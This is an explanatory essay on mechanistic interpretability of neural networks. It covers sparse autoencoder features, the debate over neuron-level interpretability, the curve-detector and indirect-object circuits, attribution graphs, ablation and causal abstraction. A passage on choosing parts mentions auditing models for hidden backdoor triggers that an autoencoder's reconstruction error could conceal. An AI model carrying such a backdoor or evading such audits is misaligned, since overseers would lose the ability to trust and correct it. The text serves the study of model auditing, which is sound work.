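The researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder learns, which determines how detailed the description is. Bricken and colleagues tried sets of learned features, which they call dictionaries, ranging from 512 to more than 131,000 features. In the smallest, a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three responded to base64. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third, which at first puzzled the researchers, to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

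A single feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of a million features became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million. It would be odd to ask whether the model really has one San Francisco feature or eleven, because the useful number depends on what needs explaining. One is enough to tell whether the model is representing the city at all, but explaining why it recommends a particular neighbourhood may take all eleven. Larger dictionaries also catch things that smaller ones miss, but even in the largest, researchers found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, all of which the model could list.

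Splitting can also cause feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a network represents the word "short" with one direction for words that begin with S and another for the word itself. As with the two neurons, activating one feature that combines both directions incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two separate ones. The autoencoder therefore learns a feature for "short" that includes the S direction, and its general feature for S stays inactive on that word.

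A feature's label could easily mislead an auditor. A feature labelled "born abroad" might respond to most foreign birthplaces but not to a country that is common in the data and has its own feature. For a person born in that country, the auditor would see no activation of the "born abroad" feature and might conclude that the network had ignored the birthplace.

### Are fine features parts of coarse ones?

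The eleven San Francisco features are like subtypes of the single feature, as dachshunds are a type of dog, and are not parts of it. The two dictionaries describe the same activations in the same layer at the same moment, and no process in the network assembles the single feature from the eleven.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this comparison more exact in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of data points, which gives them a single account of splitting, absorption and hierarchical concepts. On a definition like this, one concept falls under another if its set lies inside the other's. Human concepts and learned units match many-to-many, and Zhang and colleagues arrange them in a lattice rather than a tree, so one item can fall under several others. For example, a feature for earthquakes in San Francisco would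 fall under both "San Francisco" and "earthquakes".

Some features do break down into others, but the specific feature is the whole and the more general ones are its parts. In 2025 Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first, and a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. The smaller parts are therefore not what a finer dictionary adds.

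Finding that some directions add up to another doesn't show that any of them is a component of a mechanism, because a component also has to do something. For example, a network might represent an elephant by adding directions for large, grey and so on, and have later neurons that respond to that particular sum. A dictionary of attributes would reconstruct the activation perfectly but miss that the network treats elephants as a category, while a dictionary of animals would capture the category but miss any neuron that responds to greyness. Both sets of features can matter at once, but an autoencoder trained to use as few features as possible is unlikely to keep both.

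Bussmann and other colleagues tried to build the hierarchy in from the start. Their Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to rebuild the activation by itself, so the reconstruction error becomes a sum:

error = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₖ‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the features in the smallest dictionary and x̂ₖ uses all of them. The smallest can't rely on a special feature for "short" elsewhere, so it has to keep a general one for S that works on every word. In tests on a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, absorption fell and the features isolated concepts better, while overall reconstruction got slightly worse. This makes coarse features more trustworthy, which is valuable if an explanation has to work at two grains. But the nesting comes from the training method. It would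 appear even in a network whose own processing had no such hierarchy.

### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already weakened the case for autoencoders by showing that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of parts as learned features. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October 2026. He had worked on the studies that made superposition popular, and he now thinks their evidence was misread. For example, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

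Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer had looked interpretable. He kept the size and training data the same but added newer techniques for helping deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars of every kind, while those in the large versions covered particular cars. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated things together. Neurons seem to split into narrower categories too, but the size of the network determines how narrow they are, and an analyst can't change that.

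This tests two hypotheses against each other, at least for image classifiers. The evidence on language models is looser. It comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that looked at neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and a neuron can have a different job at each. Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain obscure.

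How impressive this is depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the share changes with how many weak activations one includes and how closely related two uses must be. He attributes most of the remaining mixture of uses to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new uses during training that build on its earlier ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That history makes sense, but someone reading a record of the model's activations would still want to know whether the neuron was responding to spelling or to home repairs. The 2023 rater also used a different rubric on a different model, so nobody can yet tell how much of the change from 0 out of 14 to 90% comes from neurons that keep more closely to one job and how much from a more generous standard.

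In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) reported more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations at each step raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning about linear scales applies to this number too. The paper also traced which other parts of the model drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

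AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because an overly broad description such as "sport" would do well for a neuron that responds only to cricket. In a harder test, the model predicted strong activations token by token, and its predictions made up for 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

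In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, give a theoretical reason to study what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same pattern to the residual stream, scaled by its activation and reversed when the activation is negative. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when it fires didn't mention that name.

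Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron can contribute one clear concept at a time but do so for unrelated reasons. Their other two findings answer objections that had seemed just as serious. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them, although researchers had thought that the same concept might look different in each layer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

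Goodfire and Anthropic still disagree about what autoencoders have found. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises Cammarata as saying that autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the features in Claude 3 Sonnet did not closely match individual neurons. Both may be right, because the researchers studied different models and attached the autoencoders in different places. Settling the disagreement would require running both comparisons on the same layer of the same model.

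### How much of a large model can anyone read?

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose roughly sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in Granite. The study also recalculated Goodfire's result to include the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire had left untouched. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

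A person could check the label of any one of those 286,000 neurons but couldn't follow all of them while the model processes a single word. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center had written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. It's hard to see what the 0.01% would be a percentage of, so the figure is best read as a judgement of how much remains to be done. It is also compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron with a known job is only an entity with an activity, in the terms of Machamer and colleagues, and a mechanistic explanation must also show how entities and activities are organised.

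Chris Potts of Stanford University, by the same account, considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. That criticism was fairer in October, when Potts made it, than it is now that the November papers have appeared. Potts does not favour autoencoders either. His earlier notes in *Methodological disaster zone* discuss the complaint that training them is "more art than science" and mention their poor results on AxBench. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

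Cammarata accepts part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a great deal, a list of neurons that each have one clear function could be accurate and still leave out most of what the network does.

The largest teams are going ahead without a complete account in terms of either neurons or learned features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make progress on directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December, after the neuron papers had come out.

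### Which parts to use

Neurons are now a sensible place to start in a recent language model. They need no extra training, and including all of them leaves no reconstruction error. This is especially useful to an auditor who suspects a backdoor, because whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct might contain the trigger. The advantage shrinks if the auditor then ignores weak activations to keep the account short. A rare behaviour may barely affect the average loss, so a 2.9% rise in loss does not show that everything important was kept.

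Learned features are worth the extra work when the distinction someone needs is spread across several neurons, or when individual neurons are too fine or too coarse for the question. A developer can choose a larger or smaller dictionary of features, but the network's neurons are fixed. Anyone who relies on a feature should look for cases where it ought to be active but isn't, because absorption causes such gaps. They should also repeat the analysis with a dictionary of another size, because a conclusion that changes with the size reflects the dictionary more than the model.

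The choice also depends on the intended use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering a model, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. In an older image network, principal components may work better than neurons. Most people use closed models, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques apply to them, because the companies don't publish the architectures.

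Neither neurons nor learned features cover the whole of a transformer, because attention heads move information between tokens. If the loan network were a transformer that read applications as text, an attention head would have to carry the birthplace from the line where the applicant wrote it to the point where the model produces the score. An explanation made only of neurons could show the birthplace at both points, but not how it moved between them.

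## Building a hierarchy from parts: two worked examples

Philosophers of science describe three steps that lead from a list of parts to a mechanism, and Rabiza applies them to neural networks. Decomposition divides the task into simpler operations and the system into parts. Localisation matches each operation to the part that performs it. Recomposition rebuilds the mechanism to check whether the parts would produce the behaviour if they worked as described.

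In practice, researchers alternate between dividing the task and finding the parts. Their first division is a guess, which they revise when they can't find a part that does what it requires. Finding parts without dividing the task tells them less about what each part does. As Vilas and colleagues recount, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in speech, but they understood each circuit's function much better once they had hypotheses about the computational steps.

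Two studies carried out all three steps in enough detail to serve as examples. One concerns an image classifier from 2014, and the other a language model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards. The models are dated, but the studies remain useful because the researchers traced one small behaviour in each model almost from end to end.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Google trained InceptionV1 to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. The training did not directly reward it for detecting curves, but *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in the model's fifth layer that detect them. Each neuron responds most strongly to arcs at one orientation, and progressively less as the arc turns away from it. Together, the ten neurons cover most orientations.

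A neuron that seems to detect curves might instead be responding to something that often appears with them. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the ten curve neurons, for instance, showed clocks. The researchers therefore drew artificial curves, some of which raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He struggled to judge faint curves because he had begun to see afterimages. The team estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The true share is probably higher, because many of the photographs he had put in other groups turned out to contain subtle curves.

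*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then explained how the network does this. It grouped the neurons of the first five layers into families that respond to similar shapes, and traced the weights from each family to the next. The earliest family consists of Gabor filters, which respond to a simple edge at a particular angle. These feed into rough line detectors called proto-lines, which feed into lines and early curves, and those feed into the ten curve detectors.

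The weights show how a network can build a curve out of straight lines. An arc is roughly a chain of short lines, each touching it at one point. A neuron for an arch has positive weights from neurons that detect a rising line on the left, a level line at the top and a falling line on the right. When all of these are active, their weighted sum is high and the arch neuron activates. The early curve detectors in the fourth layer still respond weakly to an arc turned the other way round, but those in the fifth layer do not.

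Edge filters, line neurons and curve detectors are all parts of the circuit, but the filters are not lower-level parts of the curve detectors. Craver and Bechtel's rule is that levels are related by composition, not causation, and an edge filter's activity causes activity in a line neuron. The filter is therefore an earlier stage in the circuit. The network's layers put these parts in order without making one a component of another.

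The circuit has about 50,000 parameters. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, symmetry reduced the work of understanding them about fiftyfold. The neurons in a family are roughly rotated copies of one another, so understanding one is enough to understand the others.

For the recomposition, one of the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand, without looking at the weights of InceptionV1. The resulting neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as InceptionV1's did. This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the main idea, because they could build a working version from it. It is weaker evidence of how InceptionV1 works, since two networks can give the same responses for different reasons. The weights they had traced in InceptionV1 are better evidence of that. The copy also handled colours and textures badly,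 unlike the original, so the account leaves out whatever keeps them from affecting the original.

Even the list of parts was incomplete, although Cammarata and his colleagues had spent months on the curve family instead of the week they expected. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed.

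### A repeated name in GPT-2 small

The curve study started from neurons and investigated their function, whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) started from a behaviour and looked for the parts that produce it. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

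GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. To find the heads that matter, the researchers worked backwards from the answer with a method they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the output of every head.
2. Do the same for a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that nothing in it favours "Mary".
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with the one from step 2. Make the replacement only on the paths that lead to a chosen target, such as the final prediction, without passing through other heads.
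4. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" falls.

A large fall means the head was supplying the target with information about the names. The researchers then made the heads they had found the new targets, looked for the heads that influence those, and repeated this back towards the beginning. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and can be described at four levels.

The top level of the hierarchy is a behaviour, GPT-2 small's tendency to favour the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. In 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% on the same task, presumably because it counts an answer as right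 only if the name scores higher than every other possible word.

The next level is an algorithm with three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. It lets us predict an error that the description of the behaviour doesn't. Suppose we add a sentence in the middle saying that Mary had a good day. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. Someone who knew only the behaviour would expect the model to do as well as before, because John is still the subject of the last clause. The model did get worse, favouring the wrong name in 23.4% of such passages, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This result only partly supports the algorithm, because a model that used nothing else would have had to guess. Wang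 and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without studying the circuit.

Groups of heads carry out the steps. Duplicate token heads work at the second "John" and attend to the first, giving it a large share of the mixture of information they bring over. Induction heads, with help from previous token heads, detect the repetition in another way. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry the result to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that the name mover heads give to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

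An explanation at this level predicts what kind of information passes from one step to the next. "Discard the repeated name" could mean passing on either the name itself or the place where it first occurred, and the algorithm doesn't specify which. The researchers suspected that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the place. When they replaced these heads' outputs with ones that carried altered information about position, the model's preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as when they tampered with the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the name rather than the name itself.

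Individual heads and their connections form the lowest of the four levels. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%. This surprised them, since knowledge of the groups suggests that the circuit should fail without its name movers. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers grouped the eight most influential as "backup" name movers. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the removal, and one had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Nobody could have predicted the result without knowing about these particular heads.

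The weights of a single head can also be used to predict how it handles names in general. The researchers calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The word "level" has two meanings in this list. The behaviour and the algorithm are two descriptions of the whole circuit, like the first two of Marr's three analyses. The groups are parts of the circuit and the heads are parts of the groups, so groups and heads are levels of mechanism. Localisation connects the two kinds of level by matching steps of the algorithm to groups of heads.

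To check the account as a whole, Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. They call this measure faithfulness, in a narrower sense than the usual one, because a circuit can match the model's performance without containing everything the model uses. They therefore added a test of completeness. If F is the average score difference, then for any set K of heads in the circuit,

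|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

should be small. It was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for the worst possible sets, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original score difference. The circuit and the model can thus respond very differently to the same damage.

This recomposition was also less demanding than the one for curves, because the researchers reused trained heads instead of building their own and left all the neurons in place. Removing any single block of neurons after the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks destroyed the ability. The explanation of this famous circuit is therefore incomplete, because it is unknown what the neurons contribute.

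The IOI circuit is now so well known that an AI agent may recall it rather than discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an account of the circuit by GPT-5, which describes the main groups correctly but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

### Circuit tracing in larger models

In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affect the answer attend to neither name. Larger models evidently needed a faster method, and in March 2025 Anthropic published one that automates much of the tracing.

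Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first build a replacement model. They swap the original's blocks of neurons for a cross-layer transcoder, a set of learned features that each read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the likeliest next words, and its arrows show how much one node contributes to another:

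contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can trace them back from the answer to the prompt. "Error nodes" stand for whatever the features don't reconstruct. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least important parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand.

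*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the answer "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. To test the two-step route in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

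Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. Changing those features changed how the second line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes that cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model is a rough copy. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next word as the original in half of cases, with easy words excluded. The error nodes make the graph's output match the original model's exactly for the prompt being studied, but that doesn't guarantee that both models use the same mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed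 both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar in later layers.

The diagrams that readers find easiest to follow have been tested least. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final, hand-simplified diagrams account for, because these often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as one indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. Anyone who gives users the top level of such an explanation therefore has no figure for how much was lost in simplifying it.

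The 2025 method also doesn't explain attention patterns. It copies them from the original model and holds them fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. For the sentence about Mary and John, it could show "Mary" arriving at the last word, but not how the S-inhibition heads turned attention away from "John", which is half of the mechanism. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of the attention patterns.

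Since then, researchers have applied the method to more models but have made less progress on its limitations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for models with public weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model that accepts pictures as well as text, and still relied on human experts to extract the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to FLUX.1, which generates images, and its graphs too are valid only for a single prompt. Tracing one answer now takes much less work than it did in 2022. But to explain a whole behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did, someone still has to compare many graphs and show that they share a mechanism. Different methods of finding a circuit also don't always find the same one.

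### Do large networks come apart?

Rabiza's concession that large networks may not divide neatly into parts draws on several philosophers, whose reasons differ.

Creel argues that a map of the parts explains little if the parts are tiny, simple and extremely numerous, as neurons are. The worked examples partly answer this objection, because researchers can group the parts. Grouping rotated copies made 50,000 parameters manageable, and seven groups of heads are easier to follow than 26 separate heads. But a language model may not have anything as convenient as rotational symmetry.

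Charles Rathkopf's work on complex systems raises the harder problem of non-decomposable systems, whose parts depend too heavily on one another to have stable roles. GPT-2 small shows some signs of this. If its parts worked independently, removing two of them together should do about as much harm as the sum of the harm from removing each alone. The blocks of neurons clearly don't behave this way, since the model can do without almost any one of them but can't lose them all. The backup heads also changed what they did once the name movers were removed.

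Redundant parts can still have clear roles, as the two engines do on a plane that can fly with one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them. If so, at least the four backup heads that already resembled name movers would be spares. The other four fit Rathkopf's description better, because their role changed with the state of the rest of the network.

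A part can also have several roles, and the system can still be decomposed. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated sequences, but in the IOI circuit they help to mark a position. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, so the same head can belong to two mechanisms, just as a hand is used in both writing and eating. However, explaining one behaviour helps little with explaining the next, so each additional behaviour requires more work.

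Sometimes a network has identifiable parts but no tidy algorithm. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they found several rules of thumb working in parallel. Some features estimate the size of the sum, while others look up its last digit. For example, numbers ending in 6 and 9 promote answers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. The researchers could locate the parts, but a three-step account like the one for IOI would have been false.

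Daniel Kostić objects on practical grounds that the functional complexity of these models rules out complete knowledge of their parts, activities and organisation from the start. The sizes of the best-explained circuits support his objection.

| Circuit | Phenomenon | Explained part | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve circuit in InceptionV1 | Responses of ten neurons | About 50,000 parameters | 5 to 6 million parameters |
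| IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Choice between two names in one type of sentence | 26 heads | 144 heads and 12 blocks of neurons |
| Attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku | One next word after one prompt | Often hundreds of nodes | 30 million features in the replacement model |

GPT-3, which was already old when the Haiku study appeared, has 3.5 million times as many parameters as the curve circuit. How much this difference matters depends on who needs the explanation. A developer who wants to correct one error may need only one circuit, and researchers have sometimes found such circuits. An auditor who wants assurance that a model contains nothing dangerous would also need to know about the rest of the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore calls it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough for the failures that ordinary testing misses.

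### Explaining by the pattern of connections

For systems that can't be taken apart, Rathkopf and Kostić favour topological explanations, which are based on the structure of the whole network. For example, a rumour can reach everyone in a town within a day because only a few acquaintances separate any two residents. This explains the speed without describing what any particular resident said or why. More connections make a topological explanation easier to give but a mechanistic one harder.

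Applied to an AI model, this approach might explain why the model keeps working after losing many neurons, or why a small change in one layer affects so much else. It is poorly suited to the questions people usually ask. For example, the general shape of the network won't show whether a loan applicant's place of birth raised their score. Neuroscience also gives some reason for caution about wiring diagrams. Vilas and colleagues report the criticism that projects to map every connection in the brain "overpromised and underdelivered" as explanations of what the brain can do.

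The two approaches are easier to combine than the debate suggests, because an attribution graph is itself a network. Ameisen and colleagues decide which nodes to keep with a measure that any network scientist would recognise. They put the strengths of all the direct connections into a table A, scaled so that the connections into each node add up to 1, and compute

B = A + A² + A³ + …

A contains the direct influence of each node on each other node, A² the influence that passes through one node in between, A³ through two, and so on. B therefore gives the total influence along all paths, and researchers can use it to pick out a few dozen or a few hundred nodes to examine more closely. But the calculation ignores whether a connection is positive or negative, so a node that pushed the model towards "Mary" would get the same score as one that pushed equally hard against it. To tell them apart,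 a researcher has to examine what each one does.

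## Testing a simpler account against the network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and never makes a mistake. One engineer thinks it computes x + y first and then adds z. Another thinks it computes y + z first and then adds x. Both accounts predict every output correctly, because (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), so testing the network's outputs can't show which engineer is right. But an engineer who tries to change x + y inside the network can get the wrong output if the edited units actually hold y + z.

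A short explanation given to a loan applicant or an auditor may fit every recorded decision and still describe steps that the network doesn't take. To find out whether the network takes those steps, researchers have to interfere with it while it runs.

### Removing parts

Ablation supports two tests. If a set of parts is necessary for a behaviour, the behaviour should fail without them. If the set is sufficient, the behaviour should survive when researchers ablate everything else. Arora and colleagues measure sufficiency on a scale:

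faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole model − score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1. For the test of necessity, they ablate the circuit and keep the rest, and the ideal score is 0.

Ablating a part means replacing its value, commonly with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Each can give misleading results. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats the criticism that averages can push a model into unfamiliar states and remove variation it depends on. The researchers still used averages, because swapping in values from other inputs gave good scores to circuits they found unsatisfying. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations wherever the proposed explanation implies that the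 replacement should make no difference.

Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so ablation needs a control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed its random sets. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) showed that this is an easy test to pass, using circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits for unrelated tasks mostly contained the same blocks of neurons, which may keep the network working in general rather than perform a particular task. Circuits made of individual neurons were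 specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, as when other heads seemed to take over from the name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation for such self-repair. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they turned it down by degrees. At λ = 1 the signal was normal, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at λ = −1 it had the value for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a unit further along roughly followed a straight line:

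contribution = baseline + γλ

γ was reliably negative for 52 of the 81 units that the signal could reach. These units oppose the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition, which looks like repair. Replacing the signal with a zero, average or swapped-in value weakens it by an unknown amount. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test behaved this way. The heads in that circuit may therefore change their roles less than the original experiment suggested.

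One remedy is to remove parts together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by how much they matter once other parts are gone. The ranking placed a real backup head above another head 94–97% of the time, depending on the value used to replace the removed parts, compared with 60–75% when researchers removed one head at a time.

Even a perfect ablation wouldn't settle the dispute between the two engineers, because removing the units would ruin the answer whichever partial sum the units held. The engineers need to know what the units contribute, as well as whether the network needs them.

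### Swapping values between runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the adding network to illustrate a suitable test, the interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 4, 5, 9, and record the units in question.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those units with the recorded values.
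4. Make the matching change in the simple account and compare the two outputs.

If the units hold the sum of the first two numbers, the value copied into the base run is 4 + 5 = 9. The network then adds the base run's third number, 3, and outputs 12. If the units hold the sum of the last two numbers, the copied value is 5 + 9 = 14. The network then adds the base run's first number, 1, and outputs 15.

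The source input should give different outputs under the accounts being compared. Geiger and colleagues used 4, 5, 6, which gives 12 under both accounts. The input 4, 5, 9 separates these two but doesn't rule out others. For example, if the units held only the third number, the network would also output 12, because 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. The table lists the network's output for the base input 1, 2, 3 under each combination of the three numbers that the units could hold.

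| What the copied units hold | Source 4, 5, 6 | Source 4, 5, 9 | Source 2, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First number | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Second number | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Third number | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| First + second | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| First + third | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Second + third | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 18 | 13 |

Only the source 2, 4, 7 gives a different output in every row.

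Causal abstraction extends this comparison from one trial to all of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two maps, τ and ω:

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

L is the detailed system, here the network, and H is the simple algorithm. The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, such as overwriting some units, and ω turns it into the matching intervention on the algorithm, such as setting the partial sum to 9. "Run" gives the complete state after the computation finishes, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. The equation means that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same state as making the matching change in the algorithm. It has to hold for every intervention that ω covers.

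This gives an exact sense in which a simplified explanation can still be true. The algorithm may leave out most of the network's units, as long as interventions on the parts it keeps have the right effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the idea as a common language for much of the field, including circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering.

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers sample pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

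IIA = trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all trials

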